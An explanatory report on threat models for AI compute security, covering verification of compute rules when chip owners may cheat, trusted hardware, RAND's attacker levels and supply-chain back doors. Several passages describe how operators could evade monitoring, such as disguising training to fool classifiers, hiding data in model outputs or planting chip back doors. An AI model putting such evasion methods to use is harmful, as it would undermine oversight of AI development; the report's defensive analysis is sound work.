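# Threat models and priorities for securing AI compute

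## What is AI compute security, and what does a threat model contain?

AI compute security is the protection of the chips and data centres that train and run artificial intelligence, and of the devices and procedures that check how people use this hardware. The dangers are theft, misuse, tampering and sabotage. The field draws on computer security and arms control. It became a matter of public policy in the early 2020s, when governments began to restrict the sale of AI chips and write laws that refer to the amount of computation used to train a model.

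In AI, "compute" means processing power. Its basic unit is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU). Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that an ordinary processor must handle varied and unpredictable instructions, while a GPU repeats the same few operations on many numbers at once. One accelerator is far too slow to train a leading model, so companies connect thousands of them into a cluster, where the chips exchange data fast enough to work on a single job. An AI data centre houses one or more clusters and supplies them with power and cooling.

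The size at which a cluster becomes a concern is a matter of choice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a cluster "large-scale" only if it matches the processing power of several thousand top-grade AI chips and one party controls it, even if the chips are in many different places. The paper defines large-scale use as the work that this many chips can do over several months. It avoids tying the definition to today's best chip because today's industrial hardware may be a later year's consumer hardware. It also accepts that the definition excludes small uses of a dangerous model.

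### Why governments look to compute

The usual case for compute as a point of control rests on four properties listed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Computation is quantifiable, and very few firms can make the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at roughly 90%. It also reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. Electricity, data and algorithms look like worse points of control. Electricity has too many other uses to account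 for all of it, as Baker and colleagues note, and stored data and algorithms take up hardly any space.

Governments have acted on this reasoning. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in training). But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on companies' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Export controls similarly depend on someone being able to confirm who is using a chip after it is sold, but they provide no way to do so.

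Compute is "countable" in the sense that an inspector can count chips, but finding out what the chips have been doing is much harder, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that. The four properties may also weaken. Ansari points to algorithms that get the same capability from less computation, start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, and China's investment in its own chipmaking. The advantage that governments now have over the supply chain could shrink before engineers finish the devices that depend on it.

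### The parts of a threat model

To judge whether a chip, a seal or an inspection is secure, we have to know what it must withstand. A threat model is a document that defines this by stating what needs protection, who might attack it, what abilities and access they have, what assumptions are made, and what counts as failure.

Analysts can start a threat model from known attacks or from assets, the things an attacker wants to steal or influence. If they start from attacks, they trace each step of one attack through the product, then begin again for the next. Three Intel researchers, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), argue in *Threat Modeling for AI* for starting from assets. The analyst works out once how each weakness could affect each asset, and can reuse that work when a new attack appears. They also recommend that analysts put a number on their assumptions about components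 they cannot inspect, and justify that number. This advice fits AI chips well, since hardly anyone outside the manufacturer can inspect one.

A payment terminal makes a good worked case, because the person who holds it may be the person it has to resist. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the terminals into which British shoppers put a bank card and type a PIN. The shopkeeper buys the terminal from a list that the banks approve and has free access to it from then on. Here is the threat model for a shopkeeper who is a crook:

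| Part | What it states | The payment terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What needs protection | Customers' card details and PINs |
| Adversary | Who might attack it | The shopkeeper, or a corrupt employee |
| Goal | What the adversary wants | Enough information to copy cards and withdraw money |
| Abilities | Skill, tools, time and budget | Basic technical skill, cheap tools, spare terminals to practise on |
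| Access | What the adversary can reach, and for how long | The terminal itself, unsupervised, for years |
| Trusted components | What the defender assumes to be sound | The terminal's manufacturer and the bank's own computers |
| Failure condition | What outcome counts as defeat | A PIN-stealing bug goes in undetected, within ten hours and for $25,000 or less |

The last row comes from the card company Visa. A terminal passed its evaluation if defeating the tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or if inserting a bug was detectable, took more than ten hours, or cost more than $25,000. A laboratory can test a terminal against these criteria, which it could not do if the terminal only had to be "secure".

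Drimer and colleagues bought two widely used models that had passed, for under $20 each. Neither met any of the four conditions. Most of the individual protections worked as their designers intended, and the terminals guarded the banks' and merchants' secrets fairly well, but they left customers' card details and PINs exposed. Incentives made this worse because the merchant paid for the terminal while the customer relied on it, and banks routinely accused customers who reported fraud of carelessness or complicity.

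The industry's later rules, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022), state that virtually any physical barrier can be defeated with enough time and effort. The Council therefore scores attacks by the time, expertise and equipment they take, and for many of its requirements sets a minimum score that a device must reach. Its stated aim is to make fraud rarer and limit the damage. The Council reviews the scores periodically because they go out of date. The next major version of the standard made 59 changes to the requirements, according to the Council's announcement (Malone, 2025, *Just Published*).

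### When the owner is the adversary

In ordinary data-centre security, the owner is the defender. The company that runs the building wants to keep out hackers, thieves and dishonest staff. It has the advantage of choosing the locks, hiring the guards and monitoring the alarms, and it wants to know if a sensor fails.

In verification, however, one party checks whether another is keeping to a rule, and the party under suspicion owns the machines. Baker and colleagues use two terms from computer security for these roles. The prover is the party whose compute is under examination, either a company or a whole government. The verifier is the party that examines it, which might be a national regulator, a rival state or an international body. A prover who means to cheat has the building, the staff and the tools. The prover also controls the guards and cameras that would stop a burglar, and may want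 a sensor to break.

Cloud computing lies somewhere between the two situations, and most of today's chip security was developed for it. A customer who rents a machine may not trust the firm that runs it, so chipmakers have built features that hide the customer's data from the operator's software. These features may do that job well, but Gloria Z notes that their designers had mainly software attacks in mind, and that cloud firms rely on cameras and locked cages to guard against the occasional employee who attempts a physical attack. Under a treaty, the party under suspicion owns those cages. That party may also be a state, with months of access to the hardware and some influence over the companies that make it. According to a study by the research organisation RAND, cited by Ansari, the security features of Nvidia's H100 accelerator do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack.

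The prover also faces a risk, because an inspector could steal the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), users' data and perhaps state secrets held in a data centre. A verification scheme therefore needs a second threat model in which the verifier is the adversary and the prover's secrets are the asset. Each side also has reason to suspect the equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that rivals would need to audit the hardware and software jointly before they could believe that neither contains a back door.

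The two kinds of security share some engineering. Hardware that resists a physical attack by its owner would also resist a thief, and the board expects considerable overlap between the work needed for verification and the work needed to prevent model theft. AI companies therefore have their own reason to pay for part of this work, but less reason to pay for the part that constrains them.

### Three ways a rule on compute can fail

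The scheme nuclear inspectors use to classify how a state might cheat applies fairly directly to AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear programmes into weapons programmes. For states under its comprehensive agreements, it has three general objectives: to detect the diversion of declared nuclear material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework to develop their own for AI.

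Compute is diverted when chips move to a user or place that the rules forbid. For example, a buyer in a permitted country might resell chips to a customer in a banned one. Under an export control, the transfer alone is an offence, whatever the customer then does with the chips.

Misuse of declared chips is harder to detect because no chips have to move. The prover has reported the cluster and the verifier knows where it is, but some of the work breaks the rule. The prover might describe the work falsely or leave some of it out. Baker and colleagues add a third possibility, that the prover reports forbidden work accurately and hopes nobody notices that it is forbidden. Hiding even a small share of the work can matter. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, whose owner conceals 1% of the total. The hidden share comes to 10¹⁷ operations a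 second. In 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months, it reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The remaining way to evade inspectors is never to declare the facility. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. Until 1991, inspectors looked for undeclared production only at sites that states had declared. After Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light, the IAEA set out to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 its member states approved a model agreement that gave inspectors more legal powers.

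A prover who wants to cheat needs only one of these routes to work, so Baker and colleagues infer that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. If the chances of catching a violation by each route are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the prover picks the route with the smallest, and the overall chance of detection is roughly min(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃). For example, if a verifier would catch 90% of diversions and 90% of misuse but only 20% of hidden facilities, the overall chance is about 20%, and money spent on raising either 90% figure is mostly wasted. The formula doesn't cover a prover who cheats a little by every route at once. For that case, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check lower than the overall limit, perhaps at half of it.

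### The vocabulary of trusted hardware

Many proposals for closing these routes rely on the chip itself to supply evidence. Four ideas recur in them.

A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a part of a chip that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. The hardware either blocks other software from the protected memory or encrypts data before it leaves the processor's core, so even an administrator with full control of the operating system cannot read the data.

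The *root of trust* is the component that everyone has to trust without verifying, because no lower-level component can check it. On an AI chip, it usually includes a secret key that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. Gloria Z regards this as the hardest part to accept, since anyone who holds such a key, or can certify a new one, could in principle forge the chip's reports without having the chip.

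*Attestation* is a chip's signed report of its identity and the software it is running. As the chip starts up, it computes a short digital fingerprint of each program it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the root of trust. A remote verifier then compares the fingerprints with those of approved software. A match establishes which programs loaded, but someone still has to read the code to determine whether those programs enforce the right rule.

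*Tamper-proof* hardware prevents interference, while *tamper-evident* hardware leaves traces of it that an inspector can find. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard when the prover is a state, because a state with specialist laboratories can probably defeat the protection on a few chips but would struggle to do so on thousands. The IAEA takes a similar position, offering "credible assurances" and saying that absolute assurance is impossible. Tamper evidence depends on inspection. Baker and colleagues would require random inspections of any chip whose safeguards are only tamper-evident, and Drimer and colleagues warn that seals are of very little use when the people who handle them aren't trained to spot a broken one.

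## How clear are the existing threat models, and what do they leave out?

Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, argued in 2024 that anyone who proposes a security feature for AI chips should start with the threat model, then work out the assurances that would answer it, and only then choose a mechanism. An assurance is a specific claim that must be true for the defender to meet the threat. For example, if the threat is a reseller who ships restricted chips to a banned country, the assurance is "this chip is not in country X", and a device that checks the chip's location might provide it. But if the threat is a banned company that rents the same chip over the internet, checking the location doesn't help, because the chip never moves. Someone who starts with location tracking and then looks for a use for it can easily miss this.

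Ansari complained in 2026 that the policy literature usually starts with mechanisms such as on-chip metering, attestation and kill switches, without asking whether engineers can build them, what they would cost, how long they would take, or what threat model they must meet. According to Ansari, policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists wrote almost all of this literature. Gloria Z has a similar complaint about guides to trusted execution environments, saying that most are out of date or cover only one vendor's products, which makes it hard to get a consistent picture of the problems.

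The criticism fits government rules well. Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, set reporting requirements for cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second and networking above 100 gigabits a second. The order therefore relied on cloud companies to recognise the relevant training runs and report them honestly. Ansari thinks it showed that governments can run such a system, but nobody tested whether the reporting would work with a company that wanted to hide something.

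Software that distinguishes AI training from other work has the same weakness. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw and network traffic have reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures in cooperative cloud environments. Nobody has systematically tested them on an operator who disguises training as something else, so a regulator who saw only the 95% figure could badly overestimate how well the classifiers would detect cheating.

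The charge is weaker against the engineering literature, where researchers have considered possible attacks on at least some of the best-known proposals. Ansari's paper, which proposes off-switches for chips, lists eight kinds of attack on them, from reused licences to compromised suppliers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses four mechanisms and describes possible attacks on each, drawing on a workshop of hardware security specialists and machine-learning and policy researchers.

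### Seven documents compared

Seven documents from 2024 to 2026 give a rough test of how far the gap extends. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights deals with theft, so it treats the AI company as the defender. O'Gara and colleagues cover hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are security features in or beside a chip that report or limit how people use it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one ambitious version, the "flexHEG", which combines a processor that monitors the AI chip with a sealed enclosure that protects both from tampering. Baker and colleagues cover international agreements as a whole. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips.

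The other two are technical papers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that records a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines whether an inspector could use a data centre's power use to limit how much hidden computation it can do.

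| Document | Asset | Adversary | Owner trusted? | Physical access | Trusted components | Failure condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND on model weights | Model weights | Five grades of attacker, from amateurs to leading states | Yes | By break-in or through staff | The company, but not all its staff or suppliers | An attacker of a given grade gets the weights |
| O'Gara and colleagues | True reports on training and location; limits on use | The chips' users, possibly including states | No | Yes | Secure meters, memory and keys | Cheating is too cheap; no figure |
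| Petrie and Aarne | Guarantees about past and future use; model weights | Companies, states and outside thieves | Only against theft | Yes | The monitoring processor and enclosure, after audit | Cheating is worth the cost; no figure |
| Baker and colleagues | Compliance of large-scale AI work; the prover's secrets | States determined to hide violations | No | Yes | Different for each type of check | An undetected violation using thousands of chips for months |
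| Chip Security Act | Exported AI chips | Smugglers and buyers who divert chips; abilities not stated | No | Implied | Not stated | A chip in the wrong place or hands; no tolerable number |
| Cankaya and colleagues | A complete record of data traffic; the prover's secrets | Prover and verifier, each against the other | No | Yes, but under surveillance | Optical splitters and a monitored building; no shared processor | Significant hidden data leaves the building |
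| *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* | The declared total of computation | An operator running undeclared work | No | To the machines, but not the meter | The power meter, and the claim that declared work ran | Hidden work that fits the power reading |

All six research documents name an adversary, and five of them treat the chips' owner as one. RAND's report also grades attackers and sets a security level for each grade. These models are hard to reconcile with a general claim that the field has no clear threat models. The Act comes closest to Ansari's description because it specifies a mechanism but not the skill, tools or budget of the people the mechanism must defeat.

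Petrie and Aarne are the most explicit about how the adversary depends on what the security is for. In domestic regulation, they expect a company to cheat only if it thinks it can escape detection. The company would involve few employees, since any of them might report it, and would prefer tricks that could pass for accidents, such as exploiting a flaw in the chip's built-in software. They compare this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees.

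Petrie and Aarne describe three scenarios. In one, a state secretly breaks a treaty. It could use hundreds of specialists and might have helped to design the device it wants to defeat. In another, the state breaks the treaty openly, and thousands of experts look for a flaw that works on its whole stock of chips. In the third, the owner is honest and the adversary is a thief who wants model weights and may only need to compromise one device.

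These differences affect the design. Tamper-evident seals and inspections can deter a covert adversary, which cheats only when it expects to get away with it. But a state that no longer cares about detection can break the seals, so Petrie and Aarne want the device to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can bypass the controls. A flexHEG adequate for checking past use could therefore be inadequate for guaranteeing future use, even with the same owner and chip.

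The last column of the table is much weaker than the others. Petrie and Aarne would accept a device if cheating isn't worthwhile for "most actors in most circumstances", which no laboratory could test. Their 25 design goals include resistance to physical attack, but don't specify how many hours, dollars or damaged chips an attacker should need to defeat the device. They do give rough limits on how much it may add to AI developers' costs: 1–2% normally, 5% if regulation requires it and 20% if there is high-level support.

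The overview of the same project, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), has a related problem. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want the devices to resist tampering even by states, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. That is reasonable for a new technology, but a government offered an early version would still need to know which attackers that version can stop, and the label "flexHEG" doesn't specify that.

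### What eight proposed agreements cover

A threat model can describe one route to a violation clearly and omit another. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) looked for such omissions in eight proposals for international agreements on AI. They chose proposals that describe verification or enforcement in detail and excluded those that deal mainly with institutions or introduce a single policy. The eight include Baker and colleagues' paper, the treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a plan for a "global compute pause button".

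Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks: preventing violations in monitored facilities, making sure new chips enter those facilities, and finding existing chips hidden elsewhere. They then group similar policies and record which proposals contain them.

Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and seven include challenge inspections, which let inspectors demand access to a site they suspect. Seven also include a registry of chip locations. Six would track chip production, and six would use satellites to look for hidden facilities. The more technical methods are less common. Four proposals include verification devices on the chip, and three would rerun declared work to check it.

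Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals focus more on monitored facilities than on chip acquisition or hidden capacity. Their tables list 15 kinds of policy for monitored facilities, 11 for acquisition and 8 for hidden capacity. The pause-button plan and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* have no policy for finding hidden capacity, although both have several for the other two tasks.

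These counts are only a rough measure of attention, because they depend on how Koopmanschap and Barten grouped the policies. For example, they combined visual and infrared satellite surveillance into one category but kept on-chip and off-chip verification separate. On average, each policy for hidden capacity appears in just under four proposals, about the same as each policy for monitored facilities. So most of the proposals recognise the problem of hidden chips, but they offer fewer ways to deal with it. The counts also don't measure whether any of the policies would work, and one reliable method of finding hidden data centres would be more useful than eight poor ones.

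The flexHEG literature emphasizes devices, but it also covers ways to defeat the system without breaking into an installed device. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state could compromise the factory, move a powerful model to uncontrolled hardware, use a stockpile of chips that lack the mechanism, or secretly manufacture more such chips.

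### Models that do not fit together

The main problem with the threat models in the research literature is that they are hard to combine. They don't even classify adversaries the same way. RAND grades attackers by resources and skill, while Ansari sorts them into tiers that separate companies, non-state groups and states. O'Gara and colleagues adopt an existing scale based on how much an attacker will spend and whether it minds being discovered. A state in RAND's top grade and Ansari's top tier could be either secretive or open on O'Gara's scale.

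These schemes differ because they have different purposes, but results from one cannot safely be used in another. Even if a data centre can keep its weights from a leading state, its chips might not report accurately if that state owned the building, yet either protection could be described as "secure against nation-states".

The papers also make different assumptions. Cankaya and colleagues want to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of hidden work. They do not try to confirm that the declared work ran, and they say other methods would have to measure how much of the cluster was in use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* covers that measurement, but assumes that the declared work ran and that nobody can forge the meter's readings. An agreement using both methods would still need a way to confirm the declared work, such as rerunning samples of it. Because the operator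 controls the facility, somebody would also have to guard the meter there and stop the operator from building a secret connection.

The threat models also differ in how they treat measurement error. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* sets random error in the meter to zero throughout, a sensible simplification for finding out what even a perfect meter would miss. Baker and colleagues, however, expect that small uses of a powerful model could hide within the margin of error of real sensors. Before applying a result for a perfect meter to a plan that relies on imperfect ones, a policymaker needs to work out how much extra computation the error would conceal.

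Proposals do not even agree on what counts as a violation. Only four of the eight surveyed by Koopmanschap and Barten set a numerical limit on training, and the outright bans begin anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be illegal under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty and the pause-button plan, but would need a licence under the other two. Methods designed to catch a run at the highest limit might miss one a thousand times smaller, so a claim that a method can "verify compliance" means little unless it specifies the limit.

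There is some progress towards a common model. Cankaya and colleagues state which parts of Baker and colleagues' framework their device addresses, and say that finding undeclared data centres is outside their scope. If more papers did this, readers could see which assumptions still lack support. In the research literature, the main problem is that the threat models don't fit together. The laws and bills mostly lack threat models, and failure conditions are missing almost everywhere.

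### What is missing

A verifier needs to know how much cheating is tolerable before it can decide how many records to check. Cankaya and colleagues give the chance of finding at least one false record as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the fraction of an operator's records that are false and *k* is the number the verifier checks at random. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1% of the records. If the operator falsifies only 0.01%, the chance falls to about 27%, and the verifier would need about 32,000 checks to get back to 96%. How much falsification is tolerable depends on what someone could do with the hidden work, which the formula doesn't cover.

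The tolerable number of compromised chips also depends on the asset. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing sensitive data might require only one device, while evading a licensing system might require thousands or millions. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a defence that works on 99% of chips leaves 1,000 compromised. That might be acceptable if each chip needs its own licence, but disastrous if any one chip can leak the model. Limits on cluster size fall somewhere in between. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could pass training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate, so the owner would not need to tamper with every chip.

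Detection speed also matters. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, an operator with 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days by hiding data in the model's ordinary outputs. A monthly review might prove the leak but would come too late to prevent it. Baker and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a verifier might be satisfied with 90% confidence that a party is complying, but they do not say how soon the verifier would need to reach it. The rate of false alarms also needs a limit, but Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

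**Active concealment.** Researchers list many ways to hide AI work but have measured few of them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that an operator could add irrelevant computation to confuse a classifier, or split a job among several cloud providers so that none sees the total. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not investigate deliberate concealment thoroughly and that its potential effect is very uncertain. This omission is serious because the operators who most need watching have the strongest reason to hide. Tests on undisguised facilities give only an upper limit on how well a method would work against a determined state, and its actual success could be much lower.

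Threat models for concealment inside a known data centre have a similar gap. Cankaya and colleagues concentrate on stopping large amounts of data from leaving, since most useful results are far too large for a very weak hidden channel to carry. They ask for more threat modelling of workloads whose results are small but still important. For example, a long secret computation might produce a short answer, which a limit on outgoing data would do little to stop.

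**Checks by rivals on each other.** Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the necessary controls are in place and working. They do not examine how rivals such as the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies. This omission affects one of their more reassuring conclusions, that inspectors can shut a facility down completely if monitoring leaves too much doubt about it. That may work if the facility belongs to a company and the government supports the inspectors, but a government that is itself cheating can expel them and turn the power back on.

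Even a joint audit of the checking equipment might not reassure rivals. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might use its part in the design to leave a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser attack can defeat. A state might also use the device to sabotage its rival's AI development by causing errors that slow it down. Cankaya and colleagues offer a partial answer with a gateway in which each side supplies the processors it relies on, and optical splitters let both sides observe the same signals without interfering with each other's view. This removes the need for a processor that both sides trust. But the design covers only one gateway in one data centre, and it leaves open who would guard the building.

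**Penalties.** Detection deters cheating only if a penalty follows. In a simple model, suppose a party gains *B* by cheating, spends *c* to get around the controls, has a probability *p* of being caught, and loses *L* if caught. Cheating then has an expected loss if *c* + *pL* is greater than *B*. If the controls cost almost nothing to evade, the penalty must be more than about 1.1 times the gain when the chance of detection is 90%, and more than five times the gain when it is 20%. Applying Petrie and Aarne's test, that cheating should cost more than it gains, therefore requires knowing the penalty.

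Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. Baker and colleagues also leave enforcement outside their main scope, but they list possible responses, including sanctions, export controls, withdrawal from the agreement's obligations, and cyber or military attacks. When evidence is ambiguous, they suggest first asking for clarification and then, if necessary, moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. They do not specify how strong the evidence must be for each step.

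It is also not always clear whom to punish. A cloud company may not know that a customer is breaking the rules, and a government may not know about a violation by a company on its territory. Baker and colleagues think both are likely to notice violations before an international inspector does, so they suggest requiring both to report them. Failure to report could then count as a sign of complicity. But this rule could punish an honest government that has poor monitoring, so the agreement would need to say how much a government can reasonably be expected to notice.

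## Who might attack AI compute, and what can each attacker do?

A defender needs to know what an attacker could spend and what it could do to the hardware. RAND's scale focuses on spending, while Ansari's tiers focus on hardware attacks.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). An operation belongs to a level if it is about as capable as a team of a given size with a given amount of time and money:

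- OC1, amateurs: one person with limited security training, several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2, opportunistic professionals: one capable person, several weeks and up to $10,000, plus some hacking infrastructure of their own.
- OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, or an insider with fewer resources but real access.
- OC4, ordinary operations by leading cyber powers: 100 people, including specialists in spying and physical operations, with a year, up to $10 million and state resources such as legal cover.
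- OC5, top-priority operations by the leading powers: 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of published research, several years, up to $1 billion, and access that the state has built up over decades.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, kept the same levels when they studied the theft of research ideas.

The OC levels grade operations rather than organisations. The leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they run OC5 operations against only a handful of targets. A data centre's owner therefore has to estimate how badly a state wants what is inside, as well as what the state can do.

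RAND warns that the common practice of pricing an attack by what it would cost to develop from nothing overstates the cost to a state, which keeps a stock of tools and reuses them. An attack that would cost a criminal gang $500,000 might cost an intelligence agency very little extra.

Each level of attacker has a matching security level (SL), the protection a system needs to withstand it. To decide what each SL should include, RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights and scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible. Eight of the attacks were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that defends itself well against criminals may have no defence against them.

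SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and keeping weights off employees' laptops. SL3 limits who can use the weights and requires them to use a narrow software interface that is hard to copy from. At SL4, the defender stops trusting software at critical points, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network and supervises everyone who enters. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

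RAND's claims get weaker at higher security levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On the higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A regulator who requires SL4 is therefore relying on a judgement on which RAND's experts disagreed.

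RAND's feasibility scores also apply to a single operation. If an attack has a 5% chance of success and a state makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### How far the work on Security Level 5 has got

In 2024 RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. In 2025, engineers and security strategists set up the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre firms. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in March 2026. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as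 buildings, chip features and staff vetting.

Their design has a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the machines that handle model weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, and run only code that the company has tested and signed. If everything else fails, a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth slows the theft. At one megabit a second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to leak. The limit also applies to the company, so it has to move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

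Other problems remain unsolved. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a separate processor for some of their memory isolation and code checks, and commercial chipmakers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government involvement, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data.

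The prospects are better for data centres that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents an SL5 design that engineers could build with proven technology. The design uses one-way data links and components mathematically proved to be correct. The operator has to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the design would suit national security or emergency response better than a popular chatbot. RAND recommended starting work on detailed designs and prototypes.

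In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) also held a workshop with talks on the SL5 draft, on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a government framework for AI data centres. The same month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST study of threats and security gaps, with comments due by 25 September. So by late 2026, SL5 had a preliminary standard for developing models and a design for running them. RAND's 2024 judgement was out of date for running models, but developing them at SL5 still depended on chip features and vetting powers that AI companies did not have.

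### Ansari's three tiers

The outside attackers RAND describes start with no access to the machines. Ansari considers attackers who physically possess the chip and want to defeat a device that reports or limits the chip's use.

Commercial actors are in the lowest tier. They want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties, and would mostly attack the logic of the controls. A company might modify the chip's built-in software, rearrange its workloads so that a classifier mislabels them, or exploit a mistake in how the chip checks its licence. Existing defences can in principle counter these attacks, and high-end accelerators already have some of them, such as built-in software that runs only if the manufacturer has signed it. The defences should make cheating cost more than complying.

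Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries form the middle tier. They can also attack selected chips physically. They might infer a secret key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or disturb its voltage so that a check gives the wrong answer. Much of the equipment is commercially available. Cheating should again cost these groups more than compliance, but that takes stronger hardware. One well-known proposal scatters thousands of tiny security circuits across a chip. Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for defences against physical attacks, since each circuit has a budget of about 40,000 transistors. A single sealed enclosure can concentrate its protection in one place.

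The top tier contains states with specialist semiconductor laboratories. They can open a chip, read its contents and edit individual circuits. The standard for security against these attackers is tamper evidence, meaning that tampering leaves detectable signs. Inspectors could look for those signs by cutting open sample chips or comparing them with a registry.

How well an attack scales from one chip to thousands depends on how much work must be repeated for each chip. If an attack takes effort *F* to develop and *m* to apply to each chip, attacking *n* chips takes *F* + *nm*. Laboratory editing has a high *m*. At two days per chip, one workbench would need about 55 years to edit 10,000 chips. A flaw in the built-in software may have an *m* close to zero, because the owner can use the same trick on every chip of that model. Extracting a key falls somewhere in between. The attacker has to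 repeat the work for each chip unless all the chips share a key, in which case one extraction compromises them all.

Ansari's tiers rank attackers by skill, which can be a misleading guide to how much damage they could do. A company that finds a cheap software flaw could free a whole cluster from its controls, while a state with the best laboratory in the world might free only a few dozen chips. A threat model therefore needs to include an estimate of *m* as well as who can afford *F*.

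### Why states worry about the supply chain

Ansari considers supply chain compromise the most serious state-level attack. An attacker inserts a back door while a chip is being designed, manufactured or packaged, and every chip in the production run then carries it. The preparation may be very expensive, but the extra cost per chip is almost nothing.

A back door built in at the factory also undermines the tamper-evident standard, because inspectors look for tampering by comparing a chip with an untouched one. If every chip has the back door, the seals are intact and the chips match. Inspectors could find it only by comparing the silicon with a design they trust, which is far harder than checking a seal.

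A state might weaken the meters or licence checks in its own chips so that it can cheat later, or plant a back door in chips that a rival will buy. Advanced manufacturing is concentrated in a few factories, which makes it easier to guard against both, but also means that one successful compromise would affect a large share of the world's AI chips.

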